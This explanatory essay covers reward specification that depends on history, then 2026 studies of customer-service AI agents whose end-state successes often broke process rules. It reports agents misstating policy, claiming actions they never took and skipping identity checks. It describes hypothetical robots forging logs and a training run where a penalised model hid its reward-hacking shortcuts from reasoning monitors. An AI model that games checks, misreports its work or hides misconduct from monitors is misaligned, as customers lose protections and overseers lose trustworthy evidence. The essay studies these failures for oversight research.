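Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating objectives. They proved that when reward machines are paired with any one of four other methods, each method in the pair can express tasks that the other can't. One of the four is linear temporal logic, which resembles the logic of coffee requests but refers to the future. Another of the 17 methods allows arbitrary scores on histories, which are generally too hard to optimise. They found no method that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They also point out that many programs that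 learn a reward from human judgements assume that the reward is Markov. Such a program couldn't learn the rule about permission from any number of judgements unless the state already showed whether the robot had asked.

### Who keeps the memory?

In a mathematical model, the number $m$ changes only according to the rule, but in a building, something has to store $m$, and where it is stored affects what can go wrong.

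Suppose a computer in the corridor logs the robot's requests, and the objective gives a reward if the log shows a request and the robot is in the room. The robot may be able to write to the log. If adding a line takes a second while finding someone to ask takes ten minutes, an optimizer will add the line. The objective was meant to depend on the past, but it scores a present relational property, like having a name in the university's register. A password on the log would help only by making a false entry harder to add.

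The alternative is to keep the memory outside the world the robot can affect. Reward machines work this way in simulations, where the program that runs the environment also updates the machine. The robot has no action that changes the machine's state directly, but it can still affect the machine by causing events. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a labelling function that takes the state before a step, the action, and the state after it, and identifies which of the listed events have happened. Unlisted events leave the machine's state unchanged.

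If the list of events includes entering by the door but not climbing through the window, the machine does not record a robot's entry through the window. And if "the robot asks" means that a microphone picks up the words "May I come in?", the robot can meet the condition by saying them to an empty corridor. The labelling function responds only to the input it receives, so a forger can still deceive it. But the forger has to fake a process, such as an examination, rather than its result, such as a diploma, which is usually harder.

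An AI system can also record only what happens after someone switches it on, so it can't have recorded whether a candidate passed an exam the year before. For a goal such as returning an heirloom ring, most of the important history happened before the system existed. The system can track the ring from the drawer to its owner, but it has to rely on the family's word or on documents to establish that the ring in the drawer is the right one.

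Byrnes's concepts don't need a list of events. An AI that understood "asking permission" as well as people do would see what was wrong with the empty corridor even if nobody had anticipated it. But nobody can inspect a learned concept the way we can inspect a table with four rows. A designer who needs to cover unforeseen tricks therefore has to trust the AI's concept and give up the guarantee that only a list of events can provide.

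### What five burritos can't show

We could give an AI examples and let it work out the rule, instead of writing the rule ourselves. In March 2016 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed a thought experiment about this, the burrito problem. Someone shows an AI five burritos and five other things, and wants it to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that fits the examples might allow a burrito that contains botulinum toxin, because none of the five other things contained the toxin.

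The proposed remedy is a conservative concept, a simple rule that fits the examples and allows as little else as possible. If none of the five example burritos contained poison, a narrow rule is more likely to exclude poisons that nobody thought to mention. But the rule must allow more than those five burritos, or the AI could never make a sixth.

The examples have a history as well as ingredients. Suppose a person cooked each of the five burritos in a kitchen. Two rules then fit the data $D$ equally well. Under rule $P$, a burrito is anything with the right present features. Under rule $Q$, it must have those features and a person must have cooked it. By Bayes's theorem,

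$$\frac{\Pr(P \mid D)}{\Pr(Q \mid D)} = \frac{\Pr(D \mid P)}{\Pr(D \mid Q)} \times \frac{\Pr(P)}{\Pr(Q)} = \frac{\Pr(P)}{\Pr(Q)}.$$

Both rules make these examples equally likely, so the AI remains as confident in each as it was at the start. A million more burritos from the same kitchens would not change that. The burritos also share many other historical features, such as being made on Earth, in a heated pan, by someone with hands, and the examples can't show which of these matter.

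An AI that falls back on a fixed policy will therefore go wrong with some goals, whichever policy it has.

| New case | If it copies the usual history | If it ignores history | What people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe burrito from a new kind of machine | Rejects it | Accepts it | Accept |
| A diploma from the first online examination | Rejects it | Accepts it | Accept |
| A perfect forgery of a diploma | Rejects it | Accepts it | Reject |

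To do better, the AI needs cases that have the same present features and differ only in their history, and it needs access to that history. If it sees only the document, an earned diploma labeled "yes" and a perfect forgery labeled "no" look identical, so their labels contradict each other.

Gaon and Brafman built learners that record whole histories, both those that led to a reward and those that didn't, and construct a small state machine that separates the two. The learners then add the machine's state to their description of the world. In one example, serving food is rewarded only if the person's hands were washed earlier and haven't become dirty since. A learner that had seen only cooks with clean hands would have no evidence that washing matters, but one that can experiment will eventually serve food with dirty hands and receive no reward.

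They prove that if a finite machine can describe the reward, one version of their method will eventually learn the best behaviour. This result assumes the reward already tracks the right history. The system learns what it must remember to predict the reward, but something outside the system has to detect whether anyone washed. For diplomas, that would mean letting the system forge some and having somebody catch every forgery.

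### The safest guess

Christiano (2016) suggested a way for an AI to act well without finding out which definition of a burrito is right. The AI would assign probabilities to many definitions, then make the object most likely to be a burrito rather than the most burrito-like object.

An AI that is uncertain about its objective handles origin surprisingly well. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure of rule $P$, under which only a burrito's present features matter, and gives the other 10 per cent to rule $Q$, under which a person must have cooked it. A burrito from a machine has a 90 per cent chance of counting, while one cooked by a person is certain to count because it satisfies both rules. So the AI will arrange for someone to cook the burrito, even though it thinks this probably makes no difference. For the same reason, an AI that was unsure whether a diploma has to be earned would prefer an earned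 one.

The method fails if the AI's goal is to produce as many diplomas as possible. With the charity's 4,000 hours, forging would produce an expected $4{,}000 \times 0.9 = 3{,}600$ diplomas that count, against 10 from teaching. The AI would choose teaching only if it assigned a probability above 99.75 per cent to history mattering. The method also requires the right rule to be among those the AI considers, and it cannot prevent an unwanted feature that all of those rules allow.

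Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano's method would always be conservative. If the negative examples were stale burritos, the AI might be most certain that something was a burrito if it was far less stale than any normal one. Or it might learn to predict how people classify burritos, and then produce a strange object whose appearance made them certain it was a burrito. He allowed that an AI might avoid these mistakes if it considered enough different ideas.

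Christiano (2016) doubted that an AI would extend a concept from examples in the way its designers intended. He preferred to define a burrito as whatever a particular judge would call one if it had enough time, where the judge is a process that people can run. They might check only one burrito in a hundred. The judge could then use 50 times as many resources on each check as the AI used to make the burrito, and checking would still use only half as many resources in total as production. Yudkowsky asked whether the AI could seize control of the judge's output, or use a poison that the judge's builders didn't know about.

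A powerful judge works well for checking whether a burrito is safe, because safety depends on what is in the food now and better tests will find more poisons. It works less well for checking whether a diploma was earned, which depends on how the holder got it. If the judge sees only the finished document, making it 50 times more powerful just lets it inspect the same document more closely. Using those resources to watch the exam would help more.

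### Asking before an unusual step

Conservatism can also apply to plans. A conservative planner prefers to get results the way people normally get them. It would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, not by assembling it atom by atom. If an unusual step seems much better, the planner flags it for a person to check. Similarly, the AI in Byrnes's sketch notices when a plan would lead to situations its concepts no longer fit, and then either lowers the plan's rating or asks someone what they meant.

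Asking suits goals whose limits people can recognise but couldn't list in advance. The father who promised to cook dinner doesn't have to define home cooking if the AI asks him whether the ready-made sauce counts. Unlike a rule that copies the usual history, a planner that asks can also use a harmless new oven.

Reporting unusual steps is an unreliable way for a planner to catch bad ones. Where forgery is common, a planner trained on local practice would treat it as a normal way to get a diploma and report nothing. A forger can also use only ordinary steps, such as buying paper, opening a design program, printing a page and framing it. Only the combination is suspicious, so the planner has to check whole sequences. But nearly every long sequence is new in some way, so a planner that reported every new sequence would ask about nearly every long plan.

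Suppose 1,000 plans each contain ten unusual steps, and 20 of those 10,000 steps are fraudulent. The person checking them has to review 500 steps for each fraud, and after a few hundred harmless ones she may start approving them without much thought. A stricter definition of "unusual" would reduce her work but let some of the frauds through.

The checker also depends on how the AI describes each step of its plan. "Update the register" and "add a false entry to the register" may refer to the same action. If the AI is scored on whether its plans are approved, it has a reason to choose the first description. The checker needs either a description from a source that gains nothing from her approval or time to examine the step herself.

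When the descriptions are honest, her answers also provide the contrasting cases that the five burritos did not. If the father says that ready-made sauce would break his promise but a new oven wouldn't, the AI has learned something about which parts of the history matter to him. It would still have to ask the family next door, who may not mind ready-made sauce.

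## What do AI agents do when only the end state is checked?

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, such as looking up records, sending messages and filling in forms. Developers often test an agent by comparing the database at the end of the task with the expected one. This test has the form $u(s_T)$, so it can't distinguish between two runs that end in the same state. In 2026, three groups of researchers checked the steps as well as the results, and all found that many runs that seemed successful had broken a rule.

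### Two identical bank disputes

A customer tells her bank about a payment she didn't authorise and asks it to file a dispute. The bank requires written confirmation of such reports, and a US rule called Regulation E says it must tell her this and give her the address when she makes the report. Suppose two agents each handle a case like this and file disputes with the same details, but only the first gives the customer this notice. The two dispute records are identical, but the second customer may never send the confirmation because nobody told her it was required.

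*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of 120 customer-service tasks, 20 each from banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In each task, the agent talks to a customer played by another AI model and uses software tools to look things up and prepare requests.

Each of the 53 rule cards links a requirement to the evidence that should appear in the record of a run. Ordinary programs check facts such as whether one step came before another. A language model judges questions of meaning, such as whether the agent made a misleading promise. A run passes on process only if it passes both kinds of check.

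Seven models each attempted every task, for a total of 840 runs. The agent reached the right final state in 582 runs (69.3 per cent), but it also followed the required process in only 116 (13.8 per cent). In the other 466 apparent successes (80.1 per cent of the 582), it broke at least one process rule.

Every model had runs of this kind. The gap was widest in banking, where agents reached the right final state in 94.3 per cent of runs but both reached it and followed the process in only 5.7 per cent. Two models, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tied on final states at 77.5 per cent. When process counted too, GLM-5.1 scored 21.7 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 13.3 per cent. With 120 runs per model, many such differences could be due to chance, and only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons were statistically significant.

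### Multiplying by zero

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run that reaches the right result by breaking a rule a "corrupt success". They tested three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service problems, and ran each task four times. They then replaced the benchmark's score $U$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with a gated score:

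$$U' = U \times I_1 \times I_2 \times I_3 \times I_4 \times I_5 \times I_6.$$

Each $I$ is 1 if the agent passed the corresponding check and 0 if it failed. Four checks concern honesty and obedience: whether the agent's actions followed the company's policy, whether it described that policy correctly, whether it had done what it claimed to have done, and whether it reported data accurately. The other two are whether it respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered her questions. If an agent cancels the right ticket but invents a rule to explain the fee, one factor is 0, so the whole score is 0.

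In the charity's case, thousands of diplomas could outweigh a low rating, but nothing can outweigh a factor of exactly 0, provided the judge notices the violation.

| Model | Tasks | Original success rate | Gated success rate | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
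| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The last column shows the fall in the success rate as a share of the original rate. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking under the original score but lower under the gated one. Consistency also fell. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58 per cent of retail tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24 per cent.

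Mistral-Large-3 made up flight details and miscalculated refunds. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would do something and then didn't do it. The database records bookings and refunds but not what the model told the customer, so a false statement can leave the end state unchanged.

### How much do the violations matter?

The third study reported the most striking percentage, but some of the violations it found were among the least serious. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) built AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's written instructions and checks recorded conversations against them. They applied it to 424 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. One older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 58 conversations with a perfect benchmark score, and 48 of those (83 per cent) contained at least one violation.

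The most common violation, with 449 of the 723 instances that AgentPex found, was writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. In one conversation, a customer thought she had booked some flights twice, and the agent correctly cancelled two reservations. AgentPex marked the agent down partly for a subjective remark that her itinerary "now makes more sense". The agent also lost marks for not looking up the bookings again afterwards, a requirement that came from a plan AgentPex had generated for the task, not from the rules it had extracted from the agent's instructions.

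In 11 cases the agent did a sum itself instead of using the calculator its instructions required. In Sharma and colleagues' example, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507. A customer who wants the correct total has lost nothing, because the calculator matters to her only as evidence that the sum is right.

Another model, o4-mini, changed accounts seven times without first verifying the customer's identity. Those customers may all have been genuine, but the omission matters because an agent that works this way would also have served an impostor. The missing bank notice, by contrast, matters because the customer was entitled to it whatever the outcome of her dispute.

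Counting violations hides these differences. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate treats every violation as equally serious, and suggest weighting violations by the risk they create. Some CXBench rules also aren't legal requirements. In 47 of the 466 runs with a right result and a faulty process, the agent broke a rule about reading a summary of the insurance policy before checking whether the caller had authority to report a claim. The rule came from an institution's usual workflow, and the regulations don't prescribe that order.

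The AI judges are another source of doubt. In CXBench, the judge alone rejected 329 of those 466 runs. If we count only the violations that ordinary programs found, 137 of the 582 apparent successes (23.5 per cent) still fail. A human expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with the judge on 88.3 per cent of them. The judge had accepted ten runs that the expert failed and rejected four that the expert passed, so if anything it was slightly lenient. However, the researchers had used the same 120 runs to refine the judge, which probably made the agreement look better than it would on new runs.

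Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks and confirmed about 94 to 95 per cent of them, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the violations were real, but it doesn't show how many others the judge missed. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents, so it judged some of its own runs. The benchmark caused a few of the problems. Sometimes the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, which left the agent no chance to carry the action out.

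We shouldn't treat 80 per cent, 83 per cent and the figures in the table as measuring the same thing, because each depends on how many rules the researchers counted and how strictly they applied them. A test with 50 minor rules could make almost any agent or human clerk look corrupt.

### Did training on results cause this?

None of the three studies trained a model, so they can't establish why the agents broke the rules. An agent that leaves out a notice may have learned that only results bring a reward, but it may also have misread its instructions or lost track of them in a long conversation. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare their behavior.

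An experiment by Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, bears on part of this question, and its main result points the other way. They trained models to judge other systems' work. The model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the whole solution succeeds. Its reward is 1 if that final prediction is correct and 0 if it isn't, regardless of the step labels.

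The models nevertheless became much better at labelling steps. On a test of finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution, or recognising that there wasn't one, a small model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on only 3,200 solutions. A model that checks each step carefully is more likely to be right about the answer, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards careful checking.

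Fan and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much the model's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

Here $Z$ is the written reasoning, $Y$ records which steps are correct, $D$ is whether the final result is correct, and $R$ is what the model has taken in before it starts to reason. The first term on the right is how uncertain the result is at that point. The second term grows as the model makes more errors about the result, as long as it is right more often than not. The third is the uncertainty about the result that would remain after learning which steps were correct. In mathematics this third term is small, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

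We can apply the same formula to the bank. Let $Y$ be whether the agent gave the notice and $D$ whether it filed the right dispute, and suppose that neither tells us anything about the other. Then $H(D \mid Y, R)$ equals $H(D \mid R)$, those two terms cancel, and the bound becomes

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge -H_b(P_e).$$

The right-hand side is never above zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. Training on results can teach a model to find mistakes that spoil them, but it doesn't reward checking for a missing notice, because a dispute filed without one looks just as successful.

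The experiments on agents' work fit this explanation. Training improved three judge models' ability to find the first faulty step in an agent's run by averages of 2.5, 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points, far less than in mathematics. Fan and colleagues point out that agents often fail because they left something out or didn't look for enough evidence, which may not appear as an obviously wrong step.

One weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at predicting whether a solution was correct, but its judgements of the steps improved at first and then got worse. The researchers suspect that it had found a shortcut to the verdict. A related model that had already learned to reason step by step got better at both and kept its gains. So training on results alone can make a model worse at judging the process, but doesn't always.

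All of these models were judges, and a model that can spot a skipped identity check may still skip one when acting as an agent, just as a person might when in a hurry. The experiment gives a reason to expect that training on results will leave some process rules unlearned, but it doesn't show that such training caused the violations in the three studies.

### Separate marks for process and result

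The most direct remedy is to give each run two scores. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) does this for agents that operate websites. The process score is the points the agent earned divided by the points available, and the outcome score is yes or no. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the site requires a login can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. With a single score, the agent would either be penalized for the login page or get credit for a purchase it never made.

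Rosset and colleagues' outcome score also covers more than getting the requested item. An agent that buys the right product but adds a warranty nobody asked for fails on outcome and loses some process points. Many errors of this kind leave evidence in the end state, so a better description of the end state could also catch them. Rosset and colleagues report that two earlier automatic checkers wrongly accepted at least 45 per cent and at least 22 per cent of failed runs, while theirs accepted between 1 and 8 per cent. Part of the improvement came from searching all the screenshots of a run for relevant evidence, since something that appeared halfway through may not be visible at the end.

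A judge that knows a run succeeded may score its process more leniently. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore hides the result from the judge that scores the process. It also removes the system's private reasoning from the record, so that the score depends on what the system did.

An agent's run can sometimes be checked without an AI judge. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a program that compares the record of a run with fixed rules about dates, permissions and required searches. Suppose someone asks whether an employee called Morgan could have known by 5 March that a client was likely to leave. An agent finds a report dated 12 March and answers yes. Morgan may well have known, but a report that didn't exist on 5 March can't show it. In one of Flynt's case studies, an agent gave a plausible answer without ever retrieving the document on which the answer depended.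 Two AI judges scored the answer at least 0.85 out of 1, while GroundEval scored it 0.

Fixed rules give the same verdict every time, and anyone can inspect them. But a person still has to review the rules for each task, and the rules cover only what a program can detect. The record may show that an agent opened a document but not that the document influenced its answer.

### Who keeps the log?

Process scores are only as reliable as the record they are based on. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls an agent's success verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm it. For example, an agent's final message saying it gave the notice wouldn't count, but a copy of the notice in a log kept by other software would.

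CXBench keeps such a log. The software that runs the agent's tools records every message, tool call, confirmation and submission in order, and only adds entries. Unlike the robot with access to the corridor log, the agent can't insert an entry for a notice it never sent. But the log can't show whether the customer understood what the agent told her, which matters when the agent needs her consent.

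### Steps the agent can't skip

Software can also enforce a step instead of checking it afterwards. In CXBench's usual mode, the agent can only draft a request. The customer reviews and confirms the important details, and the software then submits the request if those details still match. In the other mode, the agent submits the request itself and is responsible for getting the customer's confirmation first. Yu and colleagues compared the two modes using GPT-5.4.

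| Who submits the request | Right final state | Right final state and process |
|---|---|---|
| The software | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| The agent | 67.5% | 0.8% |
| The agent, leaving out the checks on submission | 67.5% | 18.3% |

Most of the drop from 20.8 to 0.8 per cent came from the scoring, so it is weaker evidence for enforcement than it appears. The original rules counted any submission by the agent as a violation, even in the mode that allowed submission. When the researchers removed all the checks on submission, the rate rose to 18.3 per cent, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

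However, removing all those checks goes too far in the other direction, because they included whether the customer had confirmed the request before the agent submitted it, which is what the software enforces. When the researchers removed only the ban on submitting, 9 of the 120 runs passed, compared with 22 when they removed every check on submission. The other 13 had failed one of the remaining checks, so the agent may sometimes have submitted a request without proper confirmation. The figures should be read with some caution, because Yu and colleagues write that they didn't rerun the agent for this comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the different rates of correct final states.

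The comparison suggests that enforcing one step has little effect on the others. Even when the software controlled submission, 43.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's runs reached the right final state but broke some other rule. A bank could also have the software send the written-confirmation notice, with fixed wording, before it accepts a dispute. A rule against misleading promises would be much harder to enforce with software, because an agent can mislead a customer in more ways than anyone could list.

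### A penalty on the wrong thing

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. This reasoning is also a kind of record, but the model writes it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training.

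Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026; main passage quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) found that words connected with such shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the model's conduct had greatly improved.

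If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and that number had grown by the same 26 per cent, to 126, it would have left 11 unreported at first and about 46 later. The number it reported would have fallen from 89 to about 80, even though the total rose.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the main run. It is weaker evidence about what caused the shortcuts, because neither run removed the reward for results. The main run was also small, and Google didn't use it for any released model.

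A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by not taking a shortcut or by taking it without writing about it, and the second may be much easier to learn. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Reasoning that isn't penalised is more likely to remain useful as evidence.

Developers can still have good reason to score an agent's words when the words are themselves the misconduct. For example, an agent that learns not to promise customers refunds the company won't pay has improved. But when a model writes in its reasoning that it is about to copy an answer, the misconduct is the copying, and a model trained not to write that sentence may still copy the answer.
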